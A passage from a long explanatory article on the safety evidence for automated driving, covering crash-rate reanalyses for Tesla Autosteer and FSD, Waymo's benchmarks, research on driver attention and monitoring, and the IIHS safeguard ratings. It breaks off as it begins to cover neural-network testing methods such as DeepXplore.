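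NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the miles behind its comparison. According to a footnote in its report, the agency counted all miles driven after Autosteer was installed, whether or not Autopilot was on. The comparison therefore describes, at best, cars that had Autosteer available, and cannot show how safe they were while Autosteer was steering.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data analysis company in Maryland, asked for the underlying data in February 2017 and sued for it in June. NHTSA refused the request in July, saying disclosure would cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against the agency, government lawyers released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The company published its analysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019. It paid for the lawsuit and the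 study itself and said it had no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors.

The released data contained 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The rate fell from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles, or 39 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the fall is about 21 to 52 per cent, so chance does not explain it. The problem was the mileage, because dividing a car's miles into before and after requires its odometer reading when Autosteer was installed. Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it, and for most cars one or both were missing or the two did not match.

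| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two readings match | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| There is a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the reading after installation exists | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
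| Neither exists | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

In the third and fourth rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but no miles before it. That alone raised the "before" crash rate and made the later drop look larger. In the second row, the agency left out all the miles between the two readings, which totaled 2.6 times the "before" miles it counted.

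Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete records. Their crash rate rose by 59 per cent after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. In a regression that adjusted for mileage, the odds of a crash in which an airbag deployed were 2.4 times their earlier level, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 3.8.

The data do not establish that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. Quality Control Systems Corp. said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy, and its model produced an odd result in which cars that drove further were less likely to crash. Survivorship bias may also have distorted the comparison, because cars wrecked before Autosteer arrived never received it and so never entered the data, which makes the "before" period look safer than it was. The complete records cover only 13 per cent of the cars, and nobody knows why those cars had them.

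The result in the second row of the table depends on when the missing miles were driven. The crash rate in that group fell by about three-quarters if all of them were driven after installation, and rose by about 60 per cent if all of them were driven before. The data can support either conclusion, so NHTSA should not have published a figure. The agency could have made a better comparison by asking Tesla about cars of the same models and years that never had Autopilot. It would also have helped to separate Autosteer from automatic braking and the other safety features that Tesla had switched on partway through the "before" period.

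Insurance records suggested a smaller benefit. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research body, found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13 per cent fewer collision claims. It found no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

The 40 per cent figure appeared in the report that closed NHTSA's 2016 case, and Tesla promoted it, as Insurance Journal (2019) noted. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". When the reanalysis appeared, the agency told Autocar that it was reviewing the new report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate.

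### Correcting for roads and drivers

From 2018 Tesla published a short safety report each quarter, giving the average distance between crashes with Autopilot on and with only active safety features, such as automatic braking, on. Over the next eleven quarters, cars on Autopilot went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes. These figures had the advantage of comparing Teslas with other Teslas, but the miles with and without Autopilot were driven on different kinds of roads.

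In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall, a researcher at Virginia's state transport research council, estimated how much of the gap in crash rates was due to the roads. He used two other studies to supply data that Tesla had left out. In the first, MIT researchers recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,000 miles. The cars did 93 per cent of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 per cent of their manual miles. The second followed 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014 and found that they crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

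Goodall used those ratios to split each of Tesla's crash rates into a freeway rate and a rate for other roads, then weighted the two to match ordinary American driving, 28 per cent of which is on freeways. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's reports imply 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.8 without it, a rate 51 per cent lower on Autopilot. After the adjustment the rates were 38.6 and 49.5, a difference of 22 per cent. Averaged over all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced the difference from 43 per cent to 10 per cent, and in two quarters of 2019 the adjusted rate was higher on Autopilot.

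Age matters more when Tesla's crash rates are compared with the public's. Drivers aged 16 to 24 crash at about twice the average rate. They make up 12 per cent of licensed drivers but less than 1 per cent of Tesla owners in the survey Goodall used. Adjusting for owners' ages raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 per cent.

Goodall's correction depends on the accuracy of the ratios he borrowed. The MIT cars drove mostly around Boston, and he had to treat every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. He also assumed that freeways reduce crash risk as much for Tesla drivers as for other drivers. He could not adjust for weather, or for drivers who switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving the freeway, when crashes are more likely. The remaining 10 per cent could therefore easily be zero, or somewhat more than 10. His study does show that road type alone can account for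 most of a large difference between two crash rates.

### Waymo's published record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, operates Level 4 taxis with no one at the wheel, so its crash rates measure how the automated system drives without human supervision. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five US urban areas. Waymo publishes its mileage in each area, an identifier for each crash it has reported under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and the human crash rates it uses as a benchmark, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

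| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 |

The intervals are calculated from the number of crashes and treat the benchmark as exact. The first is the widest because Waymo's figures imply only three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Three crashes are enough to show an improvement this large, but showing a 20 per cent improvement would take many more crashes.

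Calculating the human benchmark takes more work than counting Waymo's own crashes. Researchers started from police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They then weighted the human rate towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised the injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that police never hear about. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and Waymo's rate includes each of its own cars that crashes. Comparing that rate with human crashes per mile would make a self-driving fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

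The choice of human benchmark affects the size of the result. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reported reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Waymo's overall rate would still be about 66 per cent lower than the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest of the five, so an error in the benchmark could change the percentage substantially without removing the advantage.

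Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 15 crashes against an expected 404. This group includes collisions with crossing trucks. Its smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. A separate analysis, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers without using mileage. It found the two approaches consistent, since a crash type that falls by more than the average should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

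Critics raise several limits, and Waymo concedes some of them:

- **The average driver is a low bar.** As Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, noted, national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. A car that only matches the average is worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has no crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.
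- **The human fleet includes old cars.** A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, addressed this using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.
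- **The roads are limited.** Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways and includes almost no snow. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, have published freeway benchmarks for later use.
- **The miles come from many software versions.** Pooling them gives more statistical power, but the result describes the fleet's history and not necessarily the version now on the road.
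- **Some cars are empty.** A taxi between fares has nobody inside to injure. This cannot explain the similar reduction in airbag crashes, because the airbags inflate with or without passengers.

Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 US fatality rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, the largest driverless record in the United States had almost reached 275 million miles, the distance at which a record with no deaths would first have counted as evidence on fatalities.

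### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

Tesla now makes its mileage argument for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its paid Level 2 system. In 2026 its safety page reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference, according to The Next Web (2026). By then the fleet had driven more than 10 billion miles on the system, close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to prove a 20 per cent reduction in deaths. However, Tesla does not publish a death rate for those miles.

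The eightfold figure depends heavily on the comparison group. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists one major collision about every 2.2 million miles for Teslas driven by hand with their active safety features on. Compared with those cars, the advantage is about 2.4 times. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, had made the same point about Tesla's earlier highway data. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), he calculated that a claimed advantage of 5.9 times over the average driver fell to 1.8 times over other Teslas.

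Tesla says it calculates the "U.S. average" by dividing the miles driven by all US vehicles by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Its own count of major collisions relies mostly on airbags inflating, which happens in fewer crashes than towing does. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that federal data on airbag crashes were available and would have matched better. Federal sources also don't separate highways from other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla split the national rate using the proportions from its own hand-driven cars.

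Koopman and the senators also criticised how Tesla counts its own crashes. Tesla counts a crash against the system only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over to avoid a hazard and crashes six seconds later, Tesla leaves that crash out of the system's record. Cars report crashes to Tesla by radio, so Tesla may never count a crash that destroys the transmitter. Koopman added that drivers choose when to use the system and probably choose easier miles. Off highways, Teslas built before 2014, which had no active safety features, went 776,000 miles between major collisions, against 505,000 for the average US vehicle. Neither group had the automation, so the difference must come from something else about Tesla's drivers, roads or crash reporting.

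Koopman concluded that the report could not show whether the system made driving safer or more dangerous, which was fair for the 2025 comparison with the national average. Tesla has since offered a better comparison in *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its requests for exemptions from European vehicle rules. The studies compare Teslas using the system with hand-driven Teslas that have active safety features, separately for each class of road. Over nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent with the system on. This method excludes the old cars included in the national average and removes much of the mismatch in road types that Goodall corrected for. It still does not account for drivers' choice of when to switch the system on, and no outsider has the crash records needed to check the results.

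Tesla's driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, had much worse results. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla's own figure for an average driver was one minor collision every 229,000. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, but even the lowest rate in that range is higher than Tesla's benchmark. Differences in what counts as a crash probably exaggerate the gap, however. Companies must report even trivial contact by a self-driving car, and in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. The details of each crash, which Tesla has not released, could make its record look much better or much worse.

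NHTSA's order collects no mileage data, so nobody can use it alone to check these claims. The agency has described the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. In June 2026 the two senators urged the agency to require every company to report its miles, the number of its cars, the types of road they use and the method behind any public safety claim it makes.

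## Research on keeping drivers attentive

Crash rates for a Level 2 car depend on both the automation and the driver, so they are a poor measure of how well the driver supervises. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had examined this kind of supervision for decades before the Williston crash and found that people do it badly.

### What researchers knew before 2016

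In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Engineers automate a job partly because people make mistakes, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person has little to do for long periods and loses practice, yet must step in when the work is hardest. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues wrote in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) that as automation in cars improves, drivers pay less attention and are less able to resume control.

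In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to run several simulated flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. Volunteers missed more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied, an effect the researchers called complacency. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman studied automation that failed only once, which is closer to a driver's situation. Banks, Plant and Stanton cite that study in *Driver error or designer error* (2018) as evidence that people are poor at continually monitoring a highly reliable system.

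Drivers supervising an automated car can fail by looking away from the road, or by watching it but doing nothing because they expect the car to handle any hazard. Carmakers have concentrated on the first problem because sensors can detect it.

### Tesla drivers on ordinary roads

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next), drove a Tesla Model S for six months and published her observations in 2017. Her awareness was sometimes better with the automation on, but it varied more, and she was prone to distraction. She also reported mode confusion, gaps in driver training, and unexpected interactions between modes. Because she was a specialist recording her own attention, not a typical driver, her study cannot show how common these problems are, but it suggests that expertise gives little protection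 against them.

Most owners probably had fewer doubts, since *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of Tesla drivers, found high levels of trust in Autopilot. For *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* (2018), Banks and other colleagues analysed video of people using Autopilot in a Model S on open roads. They concluded that such systems increase the risk of unsafe behaviour and that designers should do more to limit it.

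Banks, Plant and Stanton tried to explain why Brown had felt able to hand over so much of the driving. They used the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser introduced in 1976. In this model, people build mental templates from experience. The templates guide what people look for and how they act, and people update them based on what they then perceive. Brown had owned his car for about nine months, and it had nearly always kept its lane and speed. Each uneventful trip would have strengthened his expectation that Autopilot could handle the driving.

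On this account, a system that works 99.9 per cent of the time harms its driver's understanding of it. Banks and colleagues therefore called the crash a "designer error". They took the term from Alphonse Chapanis, who had studied why pilots of Second World War bombers pulled up the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The explanation is plausible, but Banks and colleagues worked only from official reports and acknowledged that they could not validate it. Brown had also received seven warnings on his last trip, so he had some evidence that he needed to supervise the car.

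An MIT project that put cameras in volunteers' cars, and that also supplied Goodall's road-type data, produced more reassuring results. An early account, Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, described 34 owners who used the system mainly on highways. In 2019 the MIT researchers reported that drivers used Autopilot for about a third of their miles and generally took over when they met a difficult situation. They concluded that trust in the system had not seriously weakened drivers' vigilance.

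A 2021 MIT analysis of drivers' glances around the times they chose to switch Autopilot off found that they looked away from the road more while it was on. This is compatible with the 2019 result, because that study examined occasions when drivers had taken over and so provided little evidence about hazards they never noticed. Its volunteers also knew that cameras were recording them.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

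Victor and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers to find out what keeps people ready to intervene. In two of the experiments, 76 of the drivers met an obstacle that the car would not avoid. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed those 76 drivers' reactions in detail.

The volunteers sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a track near Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. For 30 minutes it followed another car at up to 43 mph without trouble. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

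The researchers had told the 76 volunteers that they might have to intervene for objects in the lane, and 60 of them had received classroom training. Drivers who looked away for too long got a reminder. The obstacle was briefly visible from 206 metres away before the car in front hid it again. Even so, 21 drivers (28 per cent) hit it.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the obstacle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
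| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 | 30 per cent |
| Could take hands off the wheel | 46 | 12 | 26 per cent |
| High trust in the automation | 46 | 21 | 46 per cent |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, a third had no hand on the wheel at impact and about half never steered. Afterwards, 95 per cent of them said they had expected the car to act, despite having learned otherwise.

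Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver normally brakes when an obstacle appears to grow faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more of this growth before reacting. In an earlier study they cite, drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning also braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control.

The link with trust is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers already knew whether they had crashed. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from keeping hands on the wheel, and doing so may help more in other situations. In a 2017 track study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, some drivers used a system that required hands on the wheel if they ignored visual reminders. These drivers intervened more successfully than others when the car silently drifted out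 of its lane.

The Volvo result complicates the NTSB's conclusion that Brown had time to avoid the truck. The NTSB's calculation assumes that an alert driver reacts as soon as a hazard appears. A driver who saw the trailer but expected the Tesla to brake could easily have waited until it was too late to stop, which was 3.9 seconds before impact.

### Steering torque and cameras

Autopilot's check for steering torque is cheap, because cars with electric power steering already have the sensor it needs.

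Autopilot's steering-wheel torque sensor can warn drivers who are already holding the wheel and mistake pressure from another part of the body for a hand. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded 14 people who used Autopilot for a month. In about half of the first-stage alerts for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but was not turning it enough. Drivers also silenced 126 alerts with a knee or another part of the body, and 554 by moving a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. Some carmakers use capacitive sensors, which detect touch and avoid false alarms for a light grip but cannot show where the driver is looking.

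Too much force on the steering wheel switches Autosteer off. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver said it was hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot. In its second investigation, NHTSA counted 111 crashes that followed an unintended switch-off, but it did not say how many of those drivers were responding to an alert.

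A camera facing the driver comes closer to measuring attention. Software finds the face in the image, estimates which way the head is pointing and, in better systems, follows the eyes. When the driver looks away from the road for too long, the car gives a warning. Most systems use infrared light so they also work at night. A system that tracks only the head can miss a driver who looks down at a phone without moving their head.

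Gaze tracking can also fail. In the simulator experiment *Adaptive automation*, the equipment sometimes lost track of the driver's eyes and had more trouble with some people than others. Even people coding Mueller's videos by hand could not tell where drivers were looking in about a third of the first-stage alerts, because of darkness, sunglasses and other obstacles. Infrared cameras work better in the dark, but a driver can cover the lens.

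Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A perfect gaze tracker would have classified nearly all the Volvo drivers as attentive as they drove into the obstacle. It would have flagged Brown only if he was looking away from the road.

### Drivers learn the warning pattern

The Mueller study, a May 2025 journal article from MIT and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows how drivers adapt to torque-based warnings. The 14 participants, 12 of them men, had never used partial automation. They received 90 minutes of instruction and a 2020 Model 3 to use as their own car for a month. The car had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention.

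Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. In 98 per cent of cases the driver responded before the alert went beyond its first stage, a written message with a flashing blue light. The drivers' behaviour changed over the month:

| Measure | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
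| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before its alerts escalated. By the fourth week they looked away from the road more in the seconds around an alert, spent more time on other activities, and took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended. IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

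The alert also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. In the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time. During the alert, that fell to 56 per cent because they were looking at the central screen, where the message appeared.

It is unclear whether the adaptation made these drivers safer. Frequent short lapses may be better than rare long ones, because the risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away. But the researchers studied only the periods around alerts and did not measure crash risk. The sample was also small and included only newcomers, who may behave differently after a year.

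A second study by IIHS and MIT found a similar problem among 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unaided. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which drove after Volvo had updated the lane centring and the reminders, was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the start. Pilot Assist required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but this did not stop them from doing other tasks.

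### Warnings, lockouts and road limits

A warning works only if the driver cooperates. A lockout, such as the one Tesla added in version 8 of its software, also penalises drivers who do not cooperate. Restricting the roads where the system can be used does not depend on the driver's behaviour.

Limited evidence suggests that lockouts change drivers' behaviour. Four of Mueller's 14 drivers had all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. That driver responded faster as the month went on. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on, one of them two seconds after losing it, so the slowdown alone might not have stopped them. Owners in an earlier survey found lockouts far more unpleasant than reminders, which is presumably why lockouts work, but many owners misunderstood how they operate.

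Even a lockout comes late, because escalated alerts lasted 18 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about a third of a mile. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting alerts sooner, escalating them faster, and adjusting both to the driver's record on the trip. They have not tested this, and more frequent alerts might irritate attentive drivers, many of whom already get alerts with their hands on the wheel.

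Restricting Autosteer to the kind of road it was designed for would have kept it off at Williston and Delray Beach, but not in Mountain View or Handan. Drivers can be as inattentive on a road without junctions as on any other, so road restrictions cannot replace checks on the driver.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

In March 2024 IIHS began rating how well partial automation systems guard against misuse. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes how engineers tested 14 systems. They covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In hands-free cars they also held a phone-sized foam block in both hands. The system should refuse to start in these conditions, or give an alert if it is already on.

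If the driver stays disengaged, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wants two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual message, within 10 seconds. A third kind of alert or an emergency slowdown should follow before 20 seconds. Every system should begin to slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

No system earned the top rating of good. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table shows a selection.

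| System and model tested | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate (LS) | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise (GMC Sierra) | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link (Ariya) | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise (Mustang Mach-E) | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
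| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist (C-Class) | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot (Model 3) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta (Model 3) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Super Cruise, whose camera-based monitoring the NTSB had cited in 2017 as an alternative to measuring steering-wheel torque, rated poor for monitoring because IIHS requires systems to check the driver's hands as well as the eyes. BMW's system detected hands off the wheel but failed to react when engineers covered the camera lens or the driver's face. Ford's two systems came closest to meeting the monitoring requirements but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy. They still rated poor overall because of other shortcomings, including safety features that drivers could switch off while the automation was on.

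IIHS tested Tesla software that predated the December 2023 recall, so the ratings do not describe Autopilot as it works now. In January 2026 IIHS still listed only the original 14 systems, even though it had expected carmakers to improve quickly. The ratings assess how the systems are designed, and nobody has yet shown that cars with better ratings crash less. The criteria also do not require carmakers to restrict a system to suitable roads, a limit the NTSB asked six carmakers to adopt in 2017.

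### Hands-free systems and Full Self-Driving

Hands-free systems let drivers take both hands off the wheel provided they keep watching the road. The Volvo experiment found no clear disadvantage in this, but it compared two forms of automation with each other. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared hands-free supervision with ordinary driving. In the three hazards that developed into a real threat, drivers using the automation took their first relevant action significantly later, with less time left to avoid a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the danger became urgent. A simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real crash, but the researchers noted that earlier studies had found the same delay.

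There is little evidence on how attentively people supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla's mileage figures count collisions and do not record what drivers were doing. IIHS tested a 2023 beta version, which changed lanes without driver input and switched off lane centring when the driver steered. One interviewee in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* kept hold of the wheel because the beta software sometimes jerked it, and so could take over easily. As the software improves, drivers lose that reason to hold the wheel, and Bainbridge's argument implies that their attention will decline.

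### Better monitoring or no supervisor

Researchers disagree about whether partial automation with a human supervisor can be made safe. IIHS believes effective monitoring is essential and achievable. Harkey pointed out that every category of the ratings had at least one system that did well, so carmakers already know how to fix the weaknesses, sometimes with a software update. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, an analysis of the Mountain View crash, likewise urged regulators to set minimum requirements for driver monitoring.

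Banks and colleagues doubt that efforts to keep drivers attentive will be enough. They argue that Autopilot's original design "set the driver up to fail" by requiring constant attention to a system that rarely needed it. They suggest that, because people cannot sustain that attention, carmakers might do better to concentrate on Levels 4 and 5, which need no supervisor.

The Volvo experiment offers evidence for both sides of the debate over driver monitoring. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed, which counts against relying on monitoring. However, in a further analysis, 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so a stricter system might have identified many of them before the obstacle appeared. Classroom instruction had not corrected their belief that the car would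 stop, and it is unclear whether stricter monitoring could have.

Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead. The second option could mean a car that shares the steering with the driver. IIHS gives credit to systems that let drivers adjust their position in the lane without switching off the automation, since physical involvement may also keep them mentally engaged. Pipkorn and colleagues add that drivers would probably steer more and trust the system less if its lane keeping were less precise, though few carmakers will want to sell such a system.

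*Adaptive automation* tested the opposite arrangement, in which the human drives and the automation takes over when the driver looks away. The idea is appealing because people are better at driving than at watching a machine drive. However, the experiment used a simulated track with no other traffic, and each drive lasted less than six minutes. A system that rescues distracted drivers could also encourage them to be distracted.

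The case for improving supervised systems would be stronger if they prevented crashes. Jessica Jermakian, a senior vice president of IIHS, said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (2026) that the institute's data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Front crash prevention halves front-to-rear collisions and does not need the driver to supervise it. Tesla reports fewer major collisions in cars with Full Self-Driving than in those without it, but outsiders cannot check the comparison. If the IIHS finding holds, partial automation mainly offers comfort, and even a small added risk from inattention would make its users less safe.

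Carmakers are moving towards systems that let drivers look away. St. John and Householder (2026) report in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* that General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" version of Super Cruise on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. They quote analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who expects buyers to pay more for a system that gives them back some of their time. GM is recording volunteers' eye movements, stress and sweating as they respond to different road conditions in a simulator. Drivers of an eyes-off car would not need to be constantly vigilant, but at Level 3 they must still take over when the system alerts them, after a period in which they were allowed to stop paying attention.

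## Testing and verifying the software that sees the road

In an eyes-off car, nobody is watching for a truck that the car misses, so safety depends on the software that interprets the cameras and other sensors. Much of that software consists of neural networks, which learn from examples. Starting in 2017, computer scientists published several methods for testing these networks or proving properties of them, and two of the first papers cited the Tesla crash as a reason for the work.

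### Why a learned classifier is hard to check

A neural network is made of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it. To train an image classifier, engineers run labelled pictures through it and adjust the weights until its outputs match the labels. The engineers write the training program, but nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to distinguish a truck from a bridge.

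Verification compares a system with its specification, but no document defines "truck" in terms of pixels. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, point out that researchers do not even agree on what it means for a machine learning component to be correct. Testing every input is also impossible, because the number of possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits.

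Engineers usually test a classifier on pictures they held back from training. Those pictures come from the same collection as the training set, so the score measures only how well the classifier handles pictures like the ones it learned from. A classifier trained on the backs of vehicles can score nearly 100 per cent on other backs of vehicles and still miss the side of a trailer.

Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly a program has been tested, does not show how well a neural network has been tested. It is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and a neural network runs the same lines for every picture. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks in *DeepXplore*, and ten random pictures were enough to reach 100 per cent code coverage in all of them.

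### DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates / all neurons in the network

In their small example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, a coverage of 0.625. They reasoned that each neuron responds to some feature, such as an edge or a wheel, so a neuron that no test has activated represents an untested rule. Ten random road pictures activated less than 4 per cent of the neurons in each of their three driving networks.

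Coverage does not measure whether a network's answers are right. To find errors without labelling pictures by hand, the researchers compared several networks trained for the same job, a method programmers had already used to test compilers. If two networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong.

DeepXplore starts from a picture on which all the networks agree, giving it the label c. It picks one network, j, and changes the picture x step by step to increase this sum:

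Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x), where the sum Σ runs over every network k except j

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to label c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first term keeps the other networks on the original answer, the second pushes network j away from it, and the third raises coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. The program calculates which change to each pixel raises the sum fastest, so it finds a disagreement within about a second on a laptop. To keep the pictures realistic, the researchers allowed only certain changes, such as making the whole picture lighter or darker, or adding black spots that look like dirt on the lens.

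The 15 networks covered handwritten digits, general photographs, road video and two kinds of malware. The three driving networks were versions of DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that turns a camera picture into a steering angle. Starting with 2,000 pictures for each driving network and changing only the lighting, DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 pictures on which the networks disagreed. In one example, a network correctly steered left, but when the same picture was made slightly darker, it steered right, towards a guard rail. The counts are of wrong answers to still pictures, not crashes, because no car moved in these tests.

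DeepXplore cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought this would rarely matter, because different teams build their networks independently. The Williston case suggests otherwise, since carmakers across the industry shared the same gap. Networks trained mainly on images of the backs of vehicles could easily all have failed to detect the vehicle ahead.

### DeepTest

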